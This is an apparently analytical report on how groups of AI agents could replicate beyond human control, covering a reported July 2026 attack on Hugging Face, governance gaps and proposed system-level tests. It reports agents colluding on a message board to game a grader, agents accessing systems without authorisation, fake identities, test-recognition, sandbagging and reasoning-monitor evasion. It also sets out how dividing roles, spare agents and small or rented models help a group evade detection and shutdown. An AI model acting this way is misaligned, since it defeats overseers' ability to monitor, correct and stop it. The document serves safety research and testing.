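Reid and colleagues say that one agent "or a small set of agents" might achieve rogue replication. They warn that once a replicating population is running across many organisations' systems, nobody has the authority to shut all of it down. A company can set limits in advance on how many agents it deploys and how much they spend in total. Those limits protect the company's own budget, but they don't apply to money that agents earn through an account it doesn't know about.

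The cleanup after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of the work needed to remove a replicating group. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes control software that moved itself between public services. Hugging Face closed the vulnerabilities that had let the attackers in, replaced credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, an interview with Ajeya Cotra, the host cites a Hugging Face report of a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines, which would have survived if staff had deleted only the individual programs. However, the models directing the attack ran at OpenAI, so Hugging Face never had to remove independent copies of them.

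Defenders would also struggle to prove they had succeeded. *The Closing Window* calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem, because anyone who has had access to a model could have kept a copy. After the attack, *…but have the weights left the server?* argued that OpenAI should have to show that no copy was running elsewhere, although its author thought it unlikely that one was.

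### General ability from many limited agents

Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI with general abilities may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. Their reasoning is mainly economic. A top model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialised agents and send each job to a suitable one. Standard ways for agents to communicate make this easier, and an agent that lacks a skill could buy it from another. The change might be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced better software for coordinating existing agents.

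Replication requires far fewer abilities than general intelligence does, so if the hypothesis is right, a network of agents could fill all the roles replication requires well before it could do everything a person can. An agent that earns money but can't set up a model could hire another agent to install one, even if neither agent's developer intended to build anything that replicates.

The 2026 experiments support only part of this hypothesis. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, cheap open models already had the technical skills, although two agents running the same model divided the work, with one breaking in and the other doing the copying. Cost is therefore not a strong reason to use different specialised models for that work. But a better model doesn't automatically get permission to use somebody else's account, so the hypothesis is more convincing for replication when the agents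 differ in their accounts and permissions than when they differ in skill.

Tomašev and colleagues also think a network may be easier to govern than one powerful system, because overseers can regulate transactions between agents without understanding what happens inside each model. They propose marketplaces that tie every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified owner. Barriers would stop an agent that runs code from directly contacting one with access to data. Automatic limits would apply if agents began creating new agents too quickly.

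These measures would make collective replication much harder inside such a marketplace, but would do little about a group that had left it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents are economically useful only if they can affect the outside world, and that every channel that lets them do so is also a possible way out.

### Whether specialists are harder to notice

The main argument for dividing the work is that each agent can look ordinary. Suppose a monitor flags any account that does at least three of four things: earning money anonymously, renting processors, receiving a large model file and starting a model server. It would flag a lone replicating agent, which does all four, but would miss four specialists that each do one.

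But specialists have to send each other messages, files and money, so a group of them gives investigators associates and communications to trace. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study based partly on 14 expert interviews, points out that investigators normally trace a suspect through these, and that a lone rogue agent has neither.

The risk from handovers can add up quickly. In an invented example where each copy takes three handovers and defenders notice 5% of handovers, the group has about a 21% chance of making ten copies without anyone noticing a handover. Even if defenders never noticed the specialists' own work, a lone agent would be safer unless defenders noticed its work on more than about 14% of copies.

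The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed were most confident in monitoring traffic to the companies that run advanced models, because agents that rely on these models have to send their requests through a small number of providers. Unusual bills could also be evidence, as could work far more thorough or sophisticated than its apparent purpose requires, although a specialist doing one routine job might not stand out in this way. Bollinger and colleagues rate detecting replication across servers as difficult using public information but much more feasible for a regulator with access to companies' data.

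They published in June 2026, when they had no confirmed incident to test these ideas against. The attack on Hugging Face the following month provided a partial test. Investigators used the agents' messages to reconstruct much of what had happened, but OpenAI had missed the significance of an earlier message board. Handovers clearly leave evidence, but it only helps to stop a group if somebody recognises it in time.

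It may also be hard to establish who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Attributing the attack correctly emerged as a key requirement for an international response. Attribution would be harder if the specialists belonged to different companies in different countries, even if their messages made the group easier to find.

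### Losing members

A group can survive the loss of a member because it has spare agents, not because it divides the work. Suppose defenders have a 50% chance of removing each of eight agents, independently of the others. If the eight are specialists, with two in each of four roles, the group has about a 32% chance of keeping at least one agent in every role. If each agent can do everything alone, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one survives and can start again.

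The Hugging Face agents recovered from losing their main coordinators because the other agents were interchangeable with them. A member would have been harder to replace if it alone had permission to read a file or held the only account that could receive money. If a human helper controlled that account, arresting the helper could also stop the group.

A group can protect itself by adding a second agent to every role, but it must then pay for more agents and hide more communications. Specialists are therefore most resilient when each role has many interchangeable agents, though this also gives defenders the most chances to notice one of them.

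### Whether members would stay loyal

Agents may also stop cooperating when helping the group conflicts with their own tasks. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Cotra describes an agent that started the scheme of leaving scripts behind to report on the grader. Near the end of its run, it agreed to try a riskier version, but backed out after judging that the chance of damaging its submission was above 10% and that it would learn little. Another agent asked for two more hours to work on its own task, but gave in when a coordinator pressed it to keep its promise.

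Many of the agents had less to lose than this suggests. They believed a grader would fail them whatever they did, because they had already seen answers obtained by cheating. One reasoned that its chances were "already near zero", which made sacrificing itself rational. An agent with a profitable account and a task it could still complete would have more reason to refuse.

None of the agents reported the others. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that this was partly because training had rewarded cooperation and partly because the agents ran on the same base model with similar instructions. If one agent decided to join, the others were likely to do the same. Specialists running on different models for different owners would have less in common. Anthropic's experiments, in which agents with conflicting instructions sabotaged one another, suggest that such a group could break down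 even if defenders did not intervene.

The following observations would help to settle these disagreements.

| Issue | Evidence in favour of dividing the work | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitors notice a lone agent sooner than specialists doing the same job | Messages or payments expose the specialists first |
| Resilience | The group quickly refills any role that defenders remove | Removing the scarcest role stops replication |
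| Loyalty | Agents with different owners keep cooperating when it costs them something | Members leave, keep the money or report the others |

### The hardware objection

Sceptics' best argument is that the strongest models need hardware that few people can hide. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte. Loading them takes at least 13 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes more. At the prices Air and colleagues give, 16 such processors would cost about $29,000 to $46,000 a month. A group using stolen machines would have to find this much capacity without anyone noticing the load.

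A rogue group would also have to compete for processors with legitimate companies that have more money and run stronger models. As it grew, it would need more hardware and become easier to find. These are good reasons to doubt that such a group could keep up with leading AI companies, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could survive, since survival requires much less computing power.

*The Closing Window* describes the same one-terabyte file as small. A file that size is easy to copy, and a cluster large enough to run the model could still escape monitoring. The paper describes it as very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on such a cluster.

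A replicating group might also survive by using small models, which need less hardware. The 27-billion-weight model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' experiments needed one data-centre processor. It also falls below the 40-billion-weight limit that the research group Epoch AI uses for powerful home graphics cards. Air and colleagues add that an escaped frontier system might train a smaller model to imitate it or switch to a different model altogether. Survival would then depend on whether the smaller model is good enough at the remaining roles, particularly earning money and avoiding detection.

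A group could avoid the hardware problem by renting access to a model. Bollinger and colleagues note that agents can do this under a pseudonym, without stealing weights or buying processors. However, the company running the model can close the account.

Specialists could combine the approaches, with one agent using a strong rented model for difficult decisions while others run small models on hidden machines. Losing the rented model would then weaken the group without necessarily stopping it. But the Android worm described earlier would have stopped without its controller, and nobody has shown that the rest of such a group could continue without that model.

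### Cotra's assessment after the attack

Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, gave her assessment after the report appeared in August 2026. Her main concern was a rogue deployment inside an AI company, in which agents launch other agents on the company's own computers without any person knowing. She thought this might already be possible, and was quite likely to become possible within six months unless security improved dramatically. That period runs until at least late February 2027.

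Cotra based this partly on the agents' elaborate projects to deceive an automated grader, and she doubted that hiding from people would be much harder. The agents had hardly tried to hide in July. Agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on July 19 attracted attention almost immediately, but she thought that different information about who would check their work could have made them more careful.

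She also thought that the agents had a motive to launch others, because they constantly looked for resources that would help with their tasks, and additional agents would have been one of the most useful. Robert Wiblin, discussing another METR report on rogue deployments, similarly points out that developers train models to solve problems aggressively by any means they can find. Cotra believed that the agents on the message board would probably have launched others if they had found an easy way to do it.

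Her judgement deserves weight because she had examined the agents' records, but it is still a forecast. She said that she lacked the expertise and information to assess AI companies' security fully, and the answer depends heavily on that security. She also thought deployments outside the company were plausible. Agents that could not steal their own weights might set up open models elsewhere and instruct them to help.

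Replication inside a company would require fewer roles than replication outside it. The company already has the weights and processors and pays the bills, so agents might need only permission to launch more agents and a way to keep them hidden. The company could switch them off, but it would have to find them first. In July, OpenAI needed ten days to find models even though it knew it was looking for them.

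## What company policies and laws require to be tested

OpenAI and Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but both have since removed that threshold. OpenAI's policy allows the company to test systems of agents as well as single models, but doesn't require it to test either for replication. European and Californian rules cover loss of control more broadly. They give each developer duties for its own models, so it is unclear who would be responsible for a group of agents from several developers.

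### How replication lost its place

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into tracked categories and research categories. OpenAI tests new models for tracked capabilities before release and must have safeguards ready if a model crosses a threshold. Replication was part of a tracked category called Model Autonomy until April 2025, when version 2 of the framework split that category into three. Self-improvement remained tracked, while replication and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, became research categories. OpenAI promises to study these and develop better tests for them, but Air and colleagues note that replication no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

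OpenAI said the threat models for the two demoted risks were "not yet sufficiently mature". To be tracked, a risk must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be new and measurable by tests, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these conditions replication failed to meet.

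The explanation was more convincing in April 2025 than it is now. RepliBench appeared that month, and researchers have since tested the whole chain, so a lack of tests is no longer a good reason to leave replication untracked. Doubt about severity is a better reason, because it is still unclear whether a population of agents could sustain itself.

OpenAI's definition of replication is also narrow. It covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, but only if the model can do this without using capabilities from a tracked category. Replication that relies on advanced hacking therefore falls under cybersecurity. A group that rented its servers and broke no laws would not meet the definition, however large it grew. If one agent in a group breaks into servers and another earns money legally, neither category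 might cover everything the group does.

Anthropic made a similar change in stages. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what a model can do, and replication was originally one of the capabilities that triggered stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0 in 2024 made replication a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3, and version 3.0 in 2026 dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

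In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas, and warned that OpenAI's own list of changes was incomplete. He added that other companies do some of the same things.

In OpenAI's defence, the tracked categories trigger many of the safeguards that a replication category would. A model rated High in any of them needs stricter security, which also makes its weights harder to steal. A single model that could break into well-defended servers and copy itself would probably reach the cybersecurity threshold first. But this defence is weaker for specialists, because a money agent or an agent that only installs software could run on a model that crosses no threshold.

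### Whether OpenAI's rules cover a group

OpenAI's framework covers single models and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even if OpenAI uses the system only internally. A large team of cooperating agents could qualify for testing. Testers are supposed to use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do. However, the framework doesn't specify how many agents to test or how their tools and permissions should differ, and most of its thresholds describe what "the model" can do.

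OpenAI also accepts arguments that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm, for example because it can't carry out a task autonomously or lacks the necessary access. Even if either claim is true of each agent individually, it may not be true of the group.

A bigger problem is that the framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

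This reasoning works if the two models are substitutes, because an attacker who can already use the competitor's model gains little from OpenAI's. But specialists complement each other. If a competitor releases an open model that is very good at setting up copies, an OpenAI agent with access to a company's payment system becomes more dangerous because it has a potential partner. OpenAI would have a reason to tighten its safeguards. The condition about overall risk could in principle cover this case, but only if somebody assessed the two models together. When OpenAI reviews the background risk from other companies, it considers only models that have crossed a threshold, and a useful partner may not have crossed any.

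### What the companies test before release

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still assesses capabilities in the three tracked categories. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for self-improvement. The cybersecurity and self-improvement ratings provide some evidence about the compute and training roles, but none of the three ratings measures whether an agent can earn money or keep a population running.

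OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is more relevant because it includes two tests of unwanted contact between agents. OpenAI based them on what it observed in the attack on Hugging Face.

One test used tasks very similar to those in the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, speculated in 43% of a sample of runs about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4% of runs, a large improvement, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. At that rate, 20 out of 10,000 agents would do so, and in July a single agent started the message board.

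In the other test, an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board with instructions to misbehave, for example by revealing private information or approving illicit access.

| Behaviour on the message board | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to provoke the behaviour, so the rates don't predict how often it would occur in ordinary use. More importantly for collective replication, the test involved only one agent. OpenAI had written the other messages in advance, so the test measured how a model reacts to a supposed peer and could not show what two agents in contact might accomplish. During internal testing, OpenAI had also noticed communication between agents working for the same user in Codex, its programming tool, but it says that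 neither test covers this. A person who assembled a replicating group would use agents in much the same way.

The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model sometimes attacked outside targets, and in some runs it created fake identities to win the trust of software developers. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Other models simulated the outside world, so nobody was harmed. False identities could help a group of agents open accounts, which is one of its hardest problems, but the institute did not test whether the model could pass a real identity check.

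Good results on such tests are also becoming harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That may be too strong, but a model that suspects a message board is fake may well behave differently on a real one.

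In four incidents, Claude models taking hacking tests gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing had not shown that the models might misbehave this severely. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

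In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to buy a number by using payment credentials and looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that didn't require a number. A component test of the money role, which covers earning or paying, would record this as a failure even though the model turned out not to need the money.

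Anthropic has since recreated this situation as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Each of the original incidents involved a single instance of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. The test is therefore useful for judging how one agent behaves when its task is impossible, but it provides little evidence about how groups of agents behave.

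### Changes outside the testing rules

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack mainly by changing its security and monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It had also begun removing shared services that might be vulnerable and isolating agents' workloads more strictly. These last two changes matter for groups of agents because the July agents had found one another through a shared service.

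OpenAI now uses automated monitors to examine agents' actions and reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. In June, before these rules applied, staff saw agents using a message board but let the test continue. Under the rules, they might have stopped it if the monitor had treated the board as a serious violation.

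These measures may do more against collective replication than another capability rating would, since they apply whether or not any single agent can replicate. But they protect only OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to reflect future models and the environments they operate in. The announcement does not mention replication.

### What the laws add

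Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI. Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not create duties by themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control.

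OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public account of how it meets this code and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its own list of what could cause loss of control includes self-improvement and deception but not replication. It sorts models into three tiers by their autonomy, ability to deceive and potential for unauthorised action. Only the highest tier has an example close to replication, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures".

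That tier is a poor measure of replication risk because it describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. The Qwen model that copied itself across three continents was far below that level, so a model can start replicating on poorly defended servers long before it reaches the top tier. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

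California's law focuses on catastrophic outcomes. OpenAI's framework, which follows the law's definitions, includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It also counts a model evading its developer's or user's control as a loss of control. A group of agents that escaped with its own weights would fit that description, but it might replicate quietly on rented servers for months before causing catastrophic damage, and by then it could be much harder to remove.

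Both laws also use the amount of computing that went into training to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and California's threshold is $10^{26}$. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token of text, so a model with 27 billion weights would reach the European threshold only after about

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6\times 27\times10^{9}}\approx 62\text{ trillion tokens}$$

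and the Californian one after about 620 trillion. A small open model that can fill the set-up role may therefore escape the strictest rules in both places, even if a larger model that depends on it does not.

### Who would answer for a mixed group

Suppose a compute agent runs on a GPT model, a money agent runs on a Claude model and a set-up agent runs on open Qwen weights. Together they start new agents on rented servers. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have tested their own model, and each could truthfully report that its model had not replicated alone. Alibaba could not withdraw the Qwen weights that people had already downloaded. A court or regulator might later decide that more than one company had materially contributed to any resulting harm, but that decision would not make anyone responsible for testing the three agents together.

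Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by who governs them, regardless of who developed the models. If one organisation runs every agent, it can test and stop the whole group, even if the models come from different companies. If several organisations share a platform, they need agreed rules because none of them controls everything. On the open internet, agents may have no common authority. Reid and colleagues include populations of replicating agents among their concerns, and try to identify who could act on each risk. They make no policy recommendations, so where nobody can act, they describe the gap without proposing who should fill it.

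If several companies reported incidents to the same regulator, it might notice that the reports concerned the same group of agents. OpenAI's governance framework commits it to investigating possible incidents, including ones that outsiders notice, and reporting them to the authorities when the law requires. But each company would first have to recognise its own part as an incident, and it has little reason to do so when an agent rents a server or completes a freelance job.

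An outside investigator could also look for these connections. METR has examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack, and METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Both arrangements are voluntary, and they cover separate incidents. To trace a mixed group, METR would need permission to compare the two companies' confidential records, and it would still have no records from whoever was running the Qwen agent.

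## How to test a whole system for replication

Testers could check a group of agents for replication in five ways, from a calculation based on separate test scores to long trials with hundreds of agents. Researchers have run parts of these tests, but nobody has published a trial in which specialists had to replicate together.

All five are system-level tests, which examine a set of agents with their tools and channels instead of one model. A system passes if it does not replicate. The table lists the tests roughly in order of cost.

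| Test | Question | What researchers have already run |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled audit | Can some agent fill each role? | Tests of separate steps, without pooling the results |
| Group trial | Can specialists produce a group that can do the same? | Trials of single agents and of worms |
| Role removal | Does the group need all its members? | Comparisons of teams with single agents on other tasks |
| Population scaling | Do larger groups succeed more often? | Trials on other tasks, with up to 1,024 agents |
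| Unprompted trial | Do agents replicate when nobody asks them to? | Trials of single agents |

### Pooling the scores

Testers can start with a pooled audit, in which they test each available model alone on every role and keep the best score for each role. They then compute the closure, which is everything the best performers could reach by combining their capabilities.

Testing each model in each role takes far less work than testing whole teams. With 20 models and four roles, there are $20^4=160{,}000$ ways to assign a model to each role, but testers need only $20\times4=80$ role tests. Testers should also treat copies of one model with different permissions as different specialists, because a partner's access may matter more than its skill. If each of the 20 models comes in three such versions, the 60 specialists could fill the roles in almost 13 million ways, but testers would need only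 240 role tests.

Testers then have to decide what success rate counts as having a capability. A cut-off of 50% would exclude an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, although that agent has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The cut-off should therefore be low for steps that an agent can retry unnoticed.

Choosing the best of many scores also biases the result upward. Suppose all 20 models succeed half the time at some role, and each gets ten runs. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one model succeeds eight times or more and looks much better than it is. Testers can correct this by running the winners again and using only the new results.

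The closure calculation itself is quick. *Safety is Non-Compositional* includes a method for updating the result when an analyst adds or deletes a rule, so a company could repeat the audit whenever it changes an agent's tools. An audit would use data like the AI Security Institute's RepliBench scores.

If no agent in the pool can do some necessary step, as with RepliBench's identity check, the audit rules out every team drawn from that pool. But this result doesn't cover teams that also have a leaked file, a fine-tuned model or a helper that the testers left out. Finding an agent for every role is weaker evidence of danger, because the agents may be unable or unwilling to pass work to one another. To check this, testers could keep the three best candidates for each of the four roles and try all $3^4=81$ possible teams, which is a practical number to test.

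### A trial with the whole group

In a group trial, specialists try to replicate inside a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains simulated versions of the services they would need, such as cloud hosting, payments, identity checks and a market for freelance work. Each specialist gets only its own tools and accounts. The testers tell the group to replicate because the trial measures ability rather than inclination.

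Under the second-generation criterion, the group succeeds only if its successor produces another working group. The testers should disconnect the original group before the successor starts, or the successor may borrow an account it lacks from the original. They should also start the group with less money than one successor costs, so that it has to earn the rest. If a group begins with $1,000 and a new set of servers costs $400, it can pay for two successors without earning anything.

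RepliBench already applies the second-generation criterion in one family of tasks, but to an agent working alone. The institute left end-to-end tests in realistic security environments for later, and described ControlArena, a project that imitates an AI laboratory's systems and their security, as a first step toward them.

*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a software framework for testing teams of agents, which works with several common systems for building them. It covers 20 kinds of risk: eight for single agents, six for communication and six for the whole system. One of the system-level tests examines whether agents can together reach resources that none could reach alone. The framework doesn't cover replication, but researchers can add new tests. It uses a language model to judge the results. In a replication test, testers could check more directly whether the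 successor group is running and whether it produces another.

A pass shows that this group could not complete the process with these tools in the time allowed. A short trial might have missed the behaviour seen in the July attack, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes mainly to agents that used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

Testers should also record where each run stopped. If every run ends at the identity check, the trial provides no information about the later steps. Testers can then give the group a verified account and let it continue, which would show whether the identity check is the only obstacle. If it is, one human helper could remove it.

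### How many runs are enough

A few failures don't show that a group is unable to replicate. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$, assuming that the runs are independent. Testers can exclude a success rate at 95% confidence once that chance is 5% or less:

$$0.8^{14}\approx0.044 \qquad\qquad 0.98^{149}\approx0.049$$

With no successes, 14 runs therefore exclude a success rate of 20% or more, and 149 runs exclude a rate of 2% or more.

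Which number of runs is enough depends on what the testers want to know. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a population grows only if more than 20% of its attempts succeed, so 14 failures would suggest that the tested group is below that level. But a group that succeeds 2% of the time still has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A company that wants to prevent even one successor group needs at least the larger number of runs.

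Neither figure applies to a larger group, which may have a different success rate and which nobody has run. Suppose 16 agents fail 149 times, and their true success rate is just under 2%. Crawley and Tanaka's formula predicts that 500 such agents would succeed about 13% of the time with the collaboration gain from their worked example, and about 23% of the time with the highest gain they fitted to results on software exploits. The second rate is above the break-even rate in the example. Running the small group another thousand times would give a more precise estimate for 16 agents, but it would not measure how success changes with group size.

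Records of where each run stopped can help testers judge whether a result might apply to a larger group. Adding agents may overcome slow searches or occasional mistakes, but not a missing permission.

### Taking roles away

If a group replicates, testers still have to find out whether replication required a group. They can remove one role at a time and repeat the trial, giving the missing agent's tokens to the others so that the total budget stays the same. If the group fails without its money agent but succeeds without its training agent, it needs the money agent, but another member can set up models in place of the training agent.

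A single member might also have completed the whole task alone with the group's full budget. Each specialist should therefore be tested alone, with its own tools and accounts but the whole group's tokens and time. Another agent should be tested with every member's tools and permissions. With four roles, this makes ten conditions: the full group, four groups with one role missing, four specialists working alone and one agent with full access.

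| What succeeds besides the full group | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| A specialist alone, with the group's budget | Replication did not have to be collective |
| The agent with full access, but no specialist alone | The members need one another for access |
| Neither | The group depends on different skills or on working in parallel |

Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 10% one takes about 20 runs of each condition, or 200 runs in total. Detecting smaller differences takes many more. Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents in this way, on a fixed budget, but they tested ordinary work such as financial analysis.

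Removing one agent at a time can miss agents that substitute for each other. If one member can rent servers and another can break into them, the group still succeeds when either one is removed. A tester might conclude that neither matters, although the group would fail if both were removed. Testing every possible group takes 15 conditions with four agents and 255 with eight, so testers of larger groups would have to guess which members are substitutes and remove those together.

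What testers learn also depends on when they remove an agent. Running a group without a money agent from the start tests whether the group needs one. Removing that agent halfway through tests whether the others can take over its work, as the Hugging Face agents did when they lost their coordinators. Defenders need the second result as well, because they will usually be removing agents from a running group.

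### Testing larger populations

Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers also vary the number of agents to see whether the population could grow, which they call ecological red teaming. They propose combining this with population pacing, in which a company gradually increases the number of agents it deploys, keeps that number below the estimated critical population, and makes its results available for oversight.

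Testers might run the group trial with 16, 64 and 256 agents, keep the mix of specialists the same, and measure how often groups of each size fail. If the failure rate falls as a power of the group's size, as the formula assumes, a graph of the logarithm of the failure rate against the logarithm of group size is a straight line, and its slope gives the collaboration gain. Testers can then estimate the critical population without assembling a group that large.

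The measurement would require many runs. In the worked example, doubling the group from 16 to 32 agents raises its success rate from 10% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,300 runs at each group size. Increasing the group from 16 to 256 agents raises the rate to about 18%, which testers could detect with about 270 runs at each size.

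Even these runs would not locate the threshold precisely. If the formula were exactly right and the results matched its predictions exactly, 270 runs of each size would still be compatible with a critical population anywhere from about 130 to 250,000 agents, when the true value in the example is 463. A company relying on such an estimate should therefore keep its population below the low end of the range, not just below the central value.

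Total work doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of agents, $N$. In OpenAI's published results for up to 16 agents, Crawley and Tanaka found that total text output grew roughly as $N^{0.54}$ on software exploits and $N^{0.72}$ on web searches. At those rates, 16 agents produce about 4.5 and 7.4 times as much text as one. Long trials with large groups would still take a lot of work. The 1,024 agents in Zhan and colleagues' programming experiment worked for about 4,800 hours in total, so 149 runs of that size would take about 715,000 hours, or 82 years of work by a single agent.

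Testers could save money by measuring individual steps at each group size. Agents complete single steps more often than the whole chain, so testers need fewer runs to detect an improvement. But these tests miss failures between steps.

Two other inputs are hard to measure in a laboratory, regardless of budget: how many new agents each success can support, and how quickly defenders shut agents down. A test network with unlimited simulated servers would overstate how many agents a success can support, and one without defenders would understate how quickly agents are shut down. Both inputs may also change as the population grows, because servers become scarce and larger groups are easier to detect. Passing the test at several population sizes is therefore evidence only about those sizes and that mix of agents, under the simulated conditions.

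### Trials in which nobody asks for copies

The tests above measure whether agents can replicate when they try to. In an unprompted trial, the agents instead get an ordinary task that extra copies would help them finish, with no mention of replication.

Researchers have run such trials with single agents. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models. In one task, an agent had to keep an online service's response time below 50 milliseconds as traffic rose, which it could do by starting more copies of itself on a cluster of machines. The researchers counted how many copies each agent created and how often it created more than the task required.

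This separates agents that look equally successful. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both completed the task in all ten trials. The Claude agent created 20 copies in total and never exceeded the required number, while the Qwen agent created 66 and exceeded it in every trial.

But counting excess copies misses some kinds of unwanted replication. In another version, the instructions forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. The share of trials in which o4-mini made copies fell from 90% to 20%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, but never more than the task required, so it had a perfect score for restraint even though it had ignored the ban.

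These models are now old, and ten trials are too few to show that a behaviour is rare. A model that never misbehaves in ten trials could still misbehave up to about 26% of the time. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra arguably tried to contact other agents 0.2% of the time, and ruling out a rate that low would take about 1,500 trials. Unprompted trials can therefore be the most expensive of the five for a group, even though one trial of a single agent is cheap.

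Testers might ask a group of specialist agents to process a large backlog of documents before a deadline. Together, the agents would have enough access to start a second group, but nobody would have authorised them to do so. They should also have a permitted way to ask for more resources. Testers would also run a version of the task in which extra agents would not help. If the group copied itself much more often when extra agents would help, this would suggest that the agents replicate as a means to finish their work.

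The task should normally be possible. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* used realistic, achievable tasks so that impossible goals would not distort the results. But the July attack grew largely out of impossible tasks, so testers should also run a separate version with an impossible task, where the correct response is to stop and report the problem.

A pass would mean that agents rarely replicate with the instructions and tools used in the test, not that they are unable to. Safeguards like ChatGPT's can greatly reduce misbehaviour, so testers should use the setup the agents will have in practice. For many of a company's agents, this is an internal setup with fewer safeguards.

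### Simulations and agents that recognise them

Simulated services can be too easy or too hard. An identity check that accepts any photograph would make a group look more dangerous than it is, while one that rejects every applicant would hide what the group could do with a verified account. Testers can run an easy and a hard version and treat the results as a range. If the group succeeds in 60% of easy trials and none of the hard ones, the main finding is that the outcome depends on the identity check, and testers should compare the simulated checks with a real one.

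The comparison won't stay valid for long. Reid and colleagues point out that agents change the environment they operate in, which makes earlier tests out of date, and they recommend updating simulations regularly. Real payment companies may also strengthen their checks after an incident, so a group that could open an account in the spring might be unable to in the autumn.

Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test, and this is more likely in a group. Suppose each agent has an independent 5% chance of noticing that its surroundings are simulated. In a group of 16, the chance that at least one notices is about 56%, and that agent can then alert the rest with one message. A larger trial may therefore seem less realistic to the agents in it, even if its services are the same.

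An agent that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment in which researchers told models to get particular scores, lower than they could achieve, on a general knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to underperforming. Because the researchers had asked for the low scores, the experiment doesn't show that models would underperform on their own initiative, but it does suggest that the most concerning models may also be the best at hiding an ability.

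Testers can look for hidden ability by giving the group a harmless project with the same steps as replication. The agents might have to earn money, rent a server, transfer a large data file and start an ordinary website that can launch another. If the group usually completes this project but almost never replicates, its members probably have the necessary skills and are refusing or holding back. Testers can then read the agents' reasoning to find out which.

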